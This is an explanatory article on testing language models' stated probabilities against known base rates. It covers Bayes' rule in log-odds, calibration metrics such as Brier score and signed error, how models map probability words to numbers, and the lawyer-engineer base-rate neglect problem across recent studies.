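# Testing whether language models' stated probabilities match known base rates

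## Stated probabilities, base rates and calibration

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. People ask these models how likely it is that a start-up survives its first year, or that a patient with a positive test has the disease. A stated probability is the number or phrase the model gives in reply, such as "70%" or "fairly likely".

The simplest way to check a stated probability is to ask about something whose frequency is known from records. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a relevant group, before considering the details of a particular case. If a graduate school admits 250 of every 1,000 applicants, its base rate of admission is 25%, and a tester can compare a model's answer about an applicant with that figure. How much the comparison shows depends on the question. Repeating a "25%" given in the question is much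 easier than combining it with facts about the applicant. Judging an applicant to a school whose admission rate isn't given is harder still.

### The probability a model writes and the probabilities it gives to words

A language model also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and repeats the process. When a model writes "there is a 70% chance of rain", the stated 70% is different from the probability that the model would write "70" rather than "60" or "80". Most users never see that second probability.

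Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uses a clinical example to show why the probability of a model's words is not yet a probability about the patient. Suppose "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for a patient. The model may give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for the shared meaning is still 0.60. Dixon treats a written "70%" as another separate measurement, which may partly reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

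Word probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the probability of each answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers and the models' stated confidence in them were the same throughout.

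The probability a model states for an answer can differ from the probability that it gives that answer, even when the question supplies the right number. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A every time. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. Among the newer models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave the same answer in every call, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls, which is much closer to the target. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a more extreme case in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Given a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model assigned a probability of 0.678 to the word "Heads".

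Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told models a coin's rate of heads, varied that rate, and compared the models' stated answers with the probabilities they gave to the next toss. In the three smaller models they tested, the answer to a question about the next hundred tosses moved roughly half as much as the rate to fully as much. In one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of "heads" as the next item in a sequence of tosses moved about a hundredth as much as the rate. So a model that correctly writes "25%" may still behave quite differently when it has to act out a 25% chance, and this mismatch is weak evidence that the written number is wrong.

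### Bayes' rule, first with people and then in log-odds

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. When a question includes a base rate, that rate is normally the prior.

Take 1,000 applicants to the graduate school, of whom 250 get in and 750 do not. Suppose that 60% of the successful applicants had already published a paper, and 20% of the unsuccessful ones had. That makes 150 successful applicants with a paper (60% of 250) and 150 unsuccessful applicants with a paper (20% of 750). Of the 300 people with a paper, half got in. For an applicant about whom we know only that they have published, the probability has risen from 25% to 50%. As a formula, with H for admission and E for the paper:

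P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

which here is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15).

The two publication rates affect the result only through their ratio, which is 60 to 20, or 3. This likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The applicant's starting odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 3 gives 1 to 1.

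Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above, and Bayes' rule becomes:

log-odds of posterior = log-odds of prior + ln(likelihood ratio)

For the applicant this is −1.10 + 1.10 = 0, or 50%. The scale's advantage over percentages is that a given piece of evidence moves every starting point by the same distance. In percentages, the same published paper would take an applicant from 5% to about 14% at a very selective school, but from 50% to 75% at an easier one. Likewise, a given change in the base rate shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this to study models that read a sentence stating what share of the texts came from an AI, then judge whether a particular text did. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% raises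 the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text, however human or artificial it looks.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested language models on this arithmetic. Each of 24 scenarios gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test of known accuracy. In one version, the test catches 90% of true cases (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio is 9, and the correct answers after a positive result are 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. In the other version, the rates are 80% and 5%, the ratio is 16, and the answers are 13.91%, 64% and 87.27%. Some questions gave the figures as probabilities and others as counts out of 10,000, which leave less to calculate. For example, at a base rate of 1% in the first version, 90 of the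 100 real cases test positive, as do 990 of the other 9,900, so the answer is 90 out of 1,080.

Jhang then converted the models' answers to log-odds and fitted a line against the log-odds of the base rate. Under Bayes' rule the slope of that line is 1. A slope below 1 suggests base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) examined this tendency in people. A model whose answers were all too high by the same amount in log-odds would also have a slope of 1, so Jhang also considers the height of the line and the average distance from the correct answer.

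Base-rate neglect can have a large effect when outcomes are rare. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) expresses neglect as a weight on the log-odds of the base rate, where 1 is correct and anything lower is neglect. With Jhang's 1% base rate and likelihood ratio of 9, the correct answer is about 8%, but a weight of one half gives about 47% and a weight of zero gives 90%.

The same formula has a second multiplier, which stretches or shrinks the whole sum of evidence and base rate. A slope of 0.5 could therefore come from half weight on the base rate or from a general tendency to stay close to 50%. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) make the corresponding point about people in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. From one prior and one piece of data, it is mathematically impossible to tell whether somebody has misweighted the prior or the evidence, so a tester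 has to vary both. This problem arises in practice when *Represented but misread* compares language models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For texts of the same class, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training, against 0.21 to 0.53 before. A larger response to the stated share may then mean only that the model responds more strongly to everything. In most of the models and wordings, though not all, the share did gain weight relative to the texts.

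### Calibration and the direction of errors

The correct posterior is usually unknown outside invented problems, so testers compare stated probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Many studies apply this definition to a model's confidence in its own answers, where the "event" is that the answer is correct.

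The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which n is the number of forecasts and n_m the number in bin m:

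ECE = sum over bins of (n_m / n) × |share that happened in bin m − average p in bin m|

The vertical bars drop the sign of each difference, so a bin where the model was ten points too high counts the same as one where it was ten points too low.

Average signed error shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) defines the error on each question as p − o, the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and reports the mean alongside the Brier score and ECE. One question's error is not very informative, because even a reasonable 70% forecast is off by either −30 or +70 percentage points. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's errors average out to about zero. Where the true rate is known, a tester can subtract it instead of the outcome, and then even a single answer is informative.

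The invented forecasts below show why the sign matters. Two models judge the same 400 events, in four groups of 100.

| Group | Share that happened | Model A stated | A's signed error | Model B stated | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | +10 | 10% | −10 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | +10 | 20% | −10 |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | +10 | 80% | +10 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | +10 | 90% | +10 |
| **ECE** | | 10 points | | 10 points | |
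| **Average signed error** | | | +10 | | 0 |

Models A and B both have an ECE of 10 points and a Brier score of 0.195, but Model A's stated probabilities are always too high, while Model B's are too high and too low equally often. Neither score shows this difference, even though a budget based on Model A's probabilities would be wrong in the same direction on every line. The average signed error can't be larger in size than the ECE computed on the same bins, so comparing the two shows how much of the miscalibration runs in one direction, which for Model A is all of it.

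Overconfidence is different from directional bias. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into overconfidence, where the model is too sure of the outcome it favours, and underconfidence, where it is not sure enough. On that split, Model B is overconfident in all four groups, because a model that states 10% for something that happens 20% of the time is too sure that it won't happen. Model A is overconfident in two groups and underconfident in the other two, so the split would make it look balanced, although it is the model with the directional bias.

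Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that ECE does not separate overconfidence from underconfidence, and they measure overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Across 11 models and several sets of questions, they found 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, a gap of nine points. This gap is a signed error, but it measures a model's certainty about its own answers, so it cannot show whether the model expects too many good outcomes.

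To detect optimism, the tester has to separate good outcomes from bad ones. If a model's probabilities are ten points too high for every success and ten points too low for every failure, its average signed error over an equal number of each is zero. A model can also do well on ECE with uninformative probabilities. Half of the 400 events in the table happened, so a model that answered 50% each time would have an ECE of zero and no signed error, but its Brier score of 0.25 would be worse than that of either A or B.

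### Copying, updating and estimating

Experiments on base rates set models tasks that look alike and demand different things. The graduate school can illustrate all of them.

In a copying task, the model is told that a school admits 25% of applicants and has to give an applicant's chance of getting in, which is 25%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a test of whether models favour good outcomes, includes an item of this kind, with the same rate, among its control questions. A correct answer shows that the model has found the figure and recognised that it answers the question, but not that the model would have estimated anything near 25% without being given the rate.

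The stated rate is the right answer only if the question's other details are uninformative, meaning that they have a likelihood ratio of 1. If a question says that 25% of applicants succeed and adds that this applicant owns a bicycle, the answer is still 25%. If it instead adds that the applicant has published a paper, without saying how common papers are among successful and unsuccessful applicants, the right answer is probably above 25% but can't be calculated from the text. A model that still answers 25% has copied the rate accurately but may well be wrong. For the same reason, moving away from the stated rate is not necessarily a mistake. Cho and Koshiyama found that adding one favourable sentence to scenarios without a stated rate raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points. A sentence about a founder's ten years of experience is real evidence, and without a likelihood ratio we can't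 tell whether 13 points is too many.

Details can also change which group is relevant. If the question concerns an applicant to the physics doctorate, the rate for the whole school may be the wrong one to use. In the life tables that Michael and colleagues used, the chance of reaching a given age depends on a person's sex and current age, so there is no single base rate for "a person". Respondents also may not accept the base rate they are given. Howe and colleagues note that experimenters usually assume, without measuring, that people's priors match the stated base rate. Someone who doubted the figure could therefore appear to be neglecting it.

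An updating task supplies the missing numbers. The school admits 25% of applicants, 60% of those admitted and 20% of those rejected had published a paper, and this applicant has published one. The correct answer, 50%, does not appear in the question. Wrong answers can show which mistake the model made. It would answer 25% if it ignored the paper, 75% if it ignored the base rate and started from even odds, and 60% if it confused the share of admitted applicants who had published with the share of published applicants who are admitted.

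A model that correctly repeats a rate it was told may still fail to update it correctly, because two identical estimates can change by different amounts after the same new evidence. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues asked about a told rate using two wordings that have the same answer under Bayes' rule. With one wording, new tosses never changed the model's estimate. With the other, the model gave the told rate as much weight as 54 observed tosses.

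In an estimating task, the text gives no base rate. For example, a tester might describe an applicant to a competitive graduate school who has strong grades, an average test score and a warm letter from a supervisor, and ask how likely admission is. The model has to supply a base rate for schools of this kind and decide how much each fact should count. Answers of 20% and 40% could both be defensible, and arithmetic on the text can't settle which is better. Most of what people ask in practice resembles this kind of open question. A habit of answering too high or too low can also affect these answers the most, because the text contains no figure to correct it. A tester can wait for outcomes and collect enough of them to measure calibration, or look for inconsistencies between answers.

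A complement pair tests whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent by asking separately about an event and its negation, such as whether an applicant will get in and whether the applicant will not. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, so answers of 45% and 65% cannot both be right, even though nobody knows the applicant's true chance.

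## What "likely" and "unlikely" mean to a model

Models often answer in words. Suppose a doctor tells a model that a drug has a side effect in 10% of patients, asks about the risk to one of them, and gets the answer "unlikely". To calculate the signed error, the tester has to subtract 10% from the model's answer, so they first have to decide what number "unlikely" stands for. Depending on the number they choose, the same answer can look too high, too low or exactly right.

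### From words to numbers

The most direct approach is to ask the model to give the word a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, did this with 19 models and eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz published in 1990, drawn from 20 studies of how people read such words.

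Each model received each word ten times in each of two conditions. In the first, it had to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it also had to give a reason in three or four sentences. Both prompts stated that 0 means the event will definitely not happen and 100 means it definitely will, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models generally gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37, but people also disagree with each other about that word, some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance.

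Adding the averages for opposite words gives a rough estimate of the upward shift. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the human studies and about 96 for the models, so the models' numbers are about five points higher per word. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 and 91, a difference of about four points per word. Unlike the two answers in a complement pair, these averages don't have to add up to 100, because "unlikely" need not be as far below 50 as "likely" is above it.

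Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely". It was about two points larger on average when models gave only a number, but there was no significant difference when they also gave reasons. The researchers call this result suggestive, so a tester shouldn't assume that models inflate "unlikely" more than "likely".

Asking for reasons made most models' answers steadier but didn't remove the upward shift, and it also produced some strange failures. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and at least once 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a 1 because it had judged how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text. A tester who saw only the numbers might have concluded that these models understood probability in a very unusual way.

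Tang, Shen and Kejriwal put the words into sentences in an earlier study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, they gave a model the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability of that launch. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama-2 models and ERNIE-4, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. These models are now several generations old, so their exact numbers are mostly of historical interest.

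The human estimates came from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed from them on 11 of 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12, although GPT-4 matched people well on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader would assume about 65%. GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people than GPT-4, so a more capable model does not necessarily interpret these words more as people do.

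Putting a word like "probably" in a sentence makes the test more realistic, but it also lets what the model has learned about the subject affect its answer. A number for "the local concert probably sells out quickly" may partly reflect how often concerts sell out. Petridis and colleagues left sentences out for this reason, citing a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true.

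Tang and colleagues also tried sentences about a "he" or a "she", such as "She probably takes the bus to work". Swapping the pronoun made almost no difference. With either one, the GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for several phrases the models always gave the same number. Kejriwal writes that answers often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she", but the 2024 results do not support this. In *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute, Ballon attributes the rigidity to the presence of either pronoun. That explanation is also uncertain, because the neutral sentences covered different subjects, such as film festivals and crowded museums, and the change of subject could explain the difference equally well.

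Changing the language had a large effect on a few phrases. Switching between English and Chinese moved the median for "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 points in GPT-4, but moved "highly likely" by only 10 in both. ERNIE-4, working in Chinese, also differed by 40 points from the English-language survey on "we doubt". Translation may explain this, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". A tester working in several languages therefore needs a separate set of numbers for each.

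### From numbers to words and back

A model that already has the 10% rate goes the other way, from a number to a word. The two directions don't have to match. A model might read "unlikely" as 20% but use it for anything from 5% to 35%.

Petridis and colleagues tested both directions with a round trip. They gave a model a random number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. They measured the error as the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trips per model.

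For comparison with that average, a model that always ended at 50, regardless of the question, would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error if it used only a few values. With five evenly spaced values (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90), it would be off by five points on average. In general, the minimum average error is 25 divided by the number of values.

GPT-5.5 used 15 values, which made the minimum possible error 1.7, and its average error was 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors of 6.0 and 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15.0. Four models did worse than if they had always ended at 50: Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, with errors of 26 to 28. For Mistral-7B, the researchers could not rule out that the final number was unrelated to the first. A tester would learn very little from comparing such a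 model's verbal answers with base rates.

A small round-trip error shows that a model uses its words consistently, but people might still read them differently. If a model wrote "unlikely" for 40% and then read the word back as 40%, its error would be zero.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) examines how models turn numbers into words. The researchers gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a single risk, such as a patient's risk of a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller, and had them describe it with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The main score, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher risks, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other six scored lower. GPT-5.4's phrases were also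 within about 8 percentage points, on average, of the values that published expert scales assign to them.

The weaker models might have failed to work out the probability from 100 separate figures. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the most probable value stated in the prompt, and no model improved. This suggests that the hard part was choosing the word. Even when the prompt clearly states the 10% rate, a model may not choose a suitable word for it.

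All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the risk, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. The results of Petridis and colleagues would suggest the opposite, since readers should come away with too low a probability if "unlikely" means a higher number to the model than to them. The two studies used different human benchmarks and mostly different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a tester who wants to interpret a model's probability words should measure which words it chooses for given probabilities, rather than infer this from how it interprets those words.

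### Phrases as distributions

All of these tests compare a word with a single number at some point. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) propose treating a phrase as a distribution over probabilities, a curve showing how much weight each probability gets as a reading of the phrase. They do so because one person may use "high confidence" for a whole range, such as 80% to 100%, and different people may have different ranges in mind. An average would hide the disagreement found in a survey of 142 radiologists, in which 17.6% read "possibly" as 10–25%, 16.9% as 25–75% and 4.9% as less than 5%.

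Wang and colleagues represent phrases with beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Their example for "maybe" is Beta(2,2), a broad hump centred on 50%. A phrase like "exactly equal probability" would have a much narrower hump in the same place. Both distributions average 50%, so a table with one number per phrase would show the same value for both.

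For example, suppose "unlikely" is represented by Beta(2,8), an invented distribution with an average of 20%. With the ten-point bins of expected calibration error, each "unlikely" is split between bins according to how much of the distribution falls in each. It counts as about 0.23 of an answer in the 0–10% bin, 0.34 in the 10–20% bin and 0.24 in the 20–30% bin, with the rest in higher bins. If "unlikely" were assigned only the number 20%, it would count as a whole answer in the bin for 20%.

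The choice of curves can greatly affect the result. Wang and colleagues asked three leading models of 2024 to answer science questions and pick a phrase for their confidence. With phrases and curves from a survey of people, the calibration errors were 0.20 for GPT-4o, 0.19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With phrases and curves generated by GPT-4o, the errors fell by roughly half, to 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The phrases differed as well as the curves, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the curves.

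A tester who uses curves must also choose whose readings to base them on, and in what setting. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, measured how people read 23 phrases in investment advice and in medical advice, including how imprecise each phrase was. For a question about side effects, the medical readings would be the natural choice.

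### Is a 10% side effect "unlikely"?

A survey table in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gives "unlikely" a median of 20%, with a spread of 15 points. By that standard, the model that called the 10% side effect "unlikely" overstated the risk by 10 points, and "improbable", with a median of 10%, would have been the better word. But Ballon describes a doctor who writes that serious side effects are "unlikely" and means 1% or 2%. If the patient reads the word the same way, the model understated the risk by at least 8 points.

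Fixed scales can also conflict. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of measurements and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. They marked its answers against a five-option scale and a three-option scale.

| What "unlikely" stands for | Verdict on "unlikely" for a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| 2%, as the doctor might mean it | 8 points too low |
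| 10%, if that is the model's own number for it | Correct |
| 20%, the survey median | 10 points too high |
| 13% to 41%, on the five-option scale | Wrong |
| 0% to 41%, on the three-option scale | Correct |

On the five-option scale, the right answer for 10% is "almost certainly not", though a patient might reasonably object to describing a one-in-ten outcome that way.

These verdicts don't show whether the model has the 10% rate right, so the tester can also ask for a number. If the model writes "10%" next to "unlikely", its number is right and any remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. If it writes "20%", the number is wrong. Asking separately what probability "unlikely" means helps explain the choice of word. If a model that wrote "10%" gives 10% as the meaning, it is using the word consistently, though perhaps not as its readers do. If it gives 30%, the word doesn't fit its own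 definition.

Over many questions, a difference in vocabulary can look like a directional bias. Suppose a model's numbers are all correct, but it uses each word for probabilities five points higher than people do. If the tester converts its words using the human averages, every answer will be five points too low. The model would seem to underestimate both side effects and recoveries, although the error comes only from the conversion.

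A table that assigns numbers to phrases can also measure something other than what the phrases mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave each phrase the score that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers containing it were correct. On science questions, "very likely" scored 0.355, compared with 0.853 in human ratings, and "likely" scored zero. These scores may help to spot wrong answers, but they describe how reliable the model is when it hedges. Using them to convert a statement about a patient's risk into a percentage would be a mistake.

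A probability word can affect readers differently from the number it stands for, even when that number is right. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* explains that phrases like "unlikely" lead people to think of reasons why the event won't happen. A patient who hears that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore take it less seriously than one who hears "10%". An obvious remedy is to put numbers next to the words, and *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) compared four ways of doing this in an experiment with 924 people. A base-rate test should score the number, and the word can be used to test separately how the model communicates it.

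## Lawyers and engineers: a stated group share against a personal description

A model's stated probability can be hard to score when the question gives both a base rate and a description of a person, because the description is also evidence. The best-known question of this kind comes from a 1973 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It describes Jack, a married 45-year-old father of four who is careful, conservative and ambitious. He has no interest in politics, and his hobbies include carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The description is a random pick from a set of 100, of which 30 describe engineers and 70 describe lawyers. In a second version, 70 describe engineers and 30 describe lawyers. In both versions, the respondent gives the probability that Jack is an engineer.

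People judge mainly by how closely Jack resembles their idea of an engineer, which Kahneman and Tversky called the representativeness heuristic. This is a classic case of base-rate neglect. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues describe a more extreme version with 4 engineers and 996 lawyers, where most people still say Jack is more likely to be an engineer. They would be right only if his description were more than 249 times as common among engineers as among lawyers.

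### A check that needs no likelihood ratio

With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it is less obvious what the answer should be. Nobody knows how much more common Jack's description is among engineers than among lawyers, so we can't calculate the correct probability for either version. But both versions use the same description, so its likelihood ratio, L, must be the same in both. By Bayes' rule:

odds of "engineer" with 70 engineers = 7/3 × L

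odds of "engineer" with 30 engineers = 3/7 × L

Dividing the first line by the second cancels L and leaves (7/3)², or about 5.4. A respondent who follows Bayes' rule therefore gives odds about 5.4 times as high in the first case as in the second, whatever value of L they assign to the description.

The table shows three ways of answering if the description is four times as common among engineers.

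| How the respondent answers | 30 engineers | 70 engineers | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both the share and the description | 63% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Ignores the share | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Ignores the description | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

The check detects complete base-rate neglect by the respondent who ignores the share. The respondent who repeats the share neglects the description instead, and passes. Because L cancels out, the check can't show whether a respondent took any account of the description. In this example, the respondent who ignored the share was 17 points too high, while the one who repeated it was 33 points too low, although an answer of 30% may look statistically careful.

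*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) combined the 1973 results with later replications and found that people's answers gave a ratio of about 2 when the description fitted one of the two groups, well below the 5.4 that Bayes' rule requires. On the log-odds scale, people made about 40% of the required shift.

Averaging answers across respondents can exaggerate this neglect, though. Suppose half the respondents think the description is nine times as common among engineers, the other half think it is nine times as common among lawyers, and everyone follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Their average answers would be 42% and 58%, an odds ratio of only 1.9. Few people would take Jack for a typical lawyer, so disagreement on this scale is unlikely, but milder disagreement would also lower the ratio. Calculating the ratio separately for each respondent is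 safer. This is easy with a model, which can answer the two versions in separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't affect the second.

### Models that copy the share and models that ignore it

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the problem to six models as part of a larger study. A digital twin here is a model given a real person's survey answers and asked to respond as that person would. The people were 2,058 Americans who had answered the same problem, each seeing only one version. The last column below gives the ratio of the odds, calculated from the averages.

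| Respondent | Average with 30 engineers | Average with 70 engineers | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 68% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 31% | 70% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 32% | 70% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% | 74% | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 69% | 1.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63% | 70% | 1.3 |

All six models gave a higher probability when the group had more engineers. However, Zhang and Ma report that the two DeepSeek V3 models and Qwen 2.5 Max often just returned the stated share. DeepSeek V3.1 passes the check almost perfectly, but its answers would be about the same if the question had left out the description of the person.

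Gemma-4-31B's two averages are hard to reconcile. An answer of 70% with 70 engineers implies that the description is equally common among engineers and lawyers, while 63% with 30 engineers implies that it is about four times as common among engineers. The model may repeat the stated share when that share agrees with the stereotype and follow the stereotype when the two conflict. The averages for gpt-oss-120b show a similar pattern, but an average of 55% could also come from some twins answering 30% and others 80%.

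DeepSeek V4-Flash comes closest to using both the stated share and the description. Its averages are above the stated share in both versions, and its ratio is well above the human ratio but below 5.4. Disagreement between the twins about the description could explain some of the gap between its ratio and 5.4.

These results don't show how the models would answer for themselves. A model imitating a particular person might neglect the base rate because it expects that person to. Zhang and Ma count only DeepSeek V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b as having reproduced the human result on this problem, and that count measures how well the twins matched people rather than whether they reasoned correctly.

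### The same model can make both mistakes

In Li and Rui's version of the problem, Jason is one of 100 professors, with either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the reverse. For the same description, the odds that he is a computer scientist should be 3², or 9, times as high in the first case as in the second. Li and Rui asked six models from 2023 and 2024 about three descriptions of Jason: one typical of a computer scientist, one typical of a humanities professor, and one that fitted neither especially well.

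With the neutral description, GPT-4o answered 75% and 25%, which is correct if the description is uninformative. With the computer scientist's description, it answered 78% and 74%, so the share made almost no difference. With the humanities description, it answered about 24% both times. Four of the six models had ratios of 9 or just below for the neutral description, but none exceeded 2.6 for either of the other descriptions. On the log-odds scale, GPT-4o shifted only about a tenth as far as required for the computer scientist's description, much less than people do in the lawyer-engineer problem.

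With only the neutral description, a tester would have concluded that GPT-4o handled base rates perfectly, and with only the other two, that it ignored them. The neutral result alone also can't show whether GPT-4o's answer took account of the description being uninformative or merely copied the stated share.

Replacing "indicate" with "compute" in the request for a probability could also reverse the bias, because the models then worked through Bayes' rule step by step. The best models did well on problems that gave every number. Li and Rui suggest that worked mathematics problems teach models to use the formula when a question looks like an exercise. They think training on human preferences, which compares one preferred answer with one rejected answer at a time, teaches models to look for distinctive features and ignore how common things are. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

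Other changes to the prompt seem to help less than asking for a calculation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), telling twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to ten questions about beliefs by only about three percentage points. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prompts meant to reduce bias made three models slightly less accurate on a set of judgement problems that included base rates.

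### When is 30% a reasonable answer?

A model may answer 30% because it estimates that sailing and enjoying puzzles are about as common among lawyers as among engineers. In that case, the likelihood ratio L is close to 1 and 30% is about right.

A tester can ask the model how common such a description is in each group, then calculate the probability that its estimates imply. If it estimates that the description is three times as common among engineers, its answer for a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers should be about 56%. An answer of 30% would show that the model had not used the description, even though its own estimates implied that the description was informative.

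Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used this method with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not state a base rate. They described a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, then added that one of the two people had recently performed surgery. They asked the models to estimate how likely each person was to be the doctor, before and after this news, and how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Both models' probabilities after the news were close to what their other estimates implied.

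The order of the questions affected the answers. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a 100% probability in all 210 conversations that the person who had operated was the doctor. When it gave these estimates last, its median answer was 95%. The models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which implies a probability of 100%. Giving the estimates first may have made Claude apply them more strictly. To avoid this, a tester can ask for the estimates in a separate conversation.

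Both models in the study condemned a person who had used base rates about men and women the same way the models had. A model might therefore avoid an accurate answer about gender because it seems unfair, and a tester could mistake this for base-rate neglect. Questions about lawyers and engineers are less likely to cause this problem.

### Measuring the strength of a stereotype

A tester can also detect copying by keeping the share fixed and changing the description. If 30 of the people are engineers, the stated probability that the person described is an engineer should be higher for somebody who loves mathematical puzzles than for somebody who loves courtroom debate. To know how much higher, the tester needs an estimate of how much more likely each description is to fit an engineer than a lawyer.

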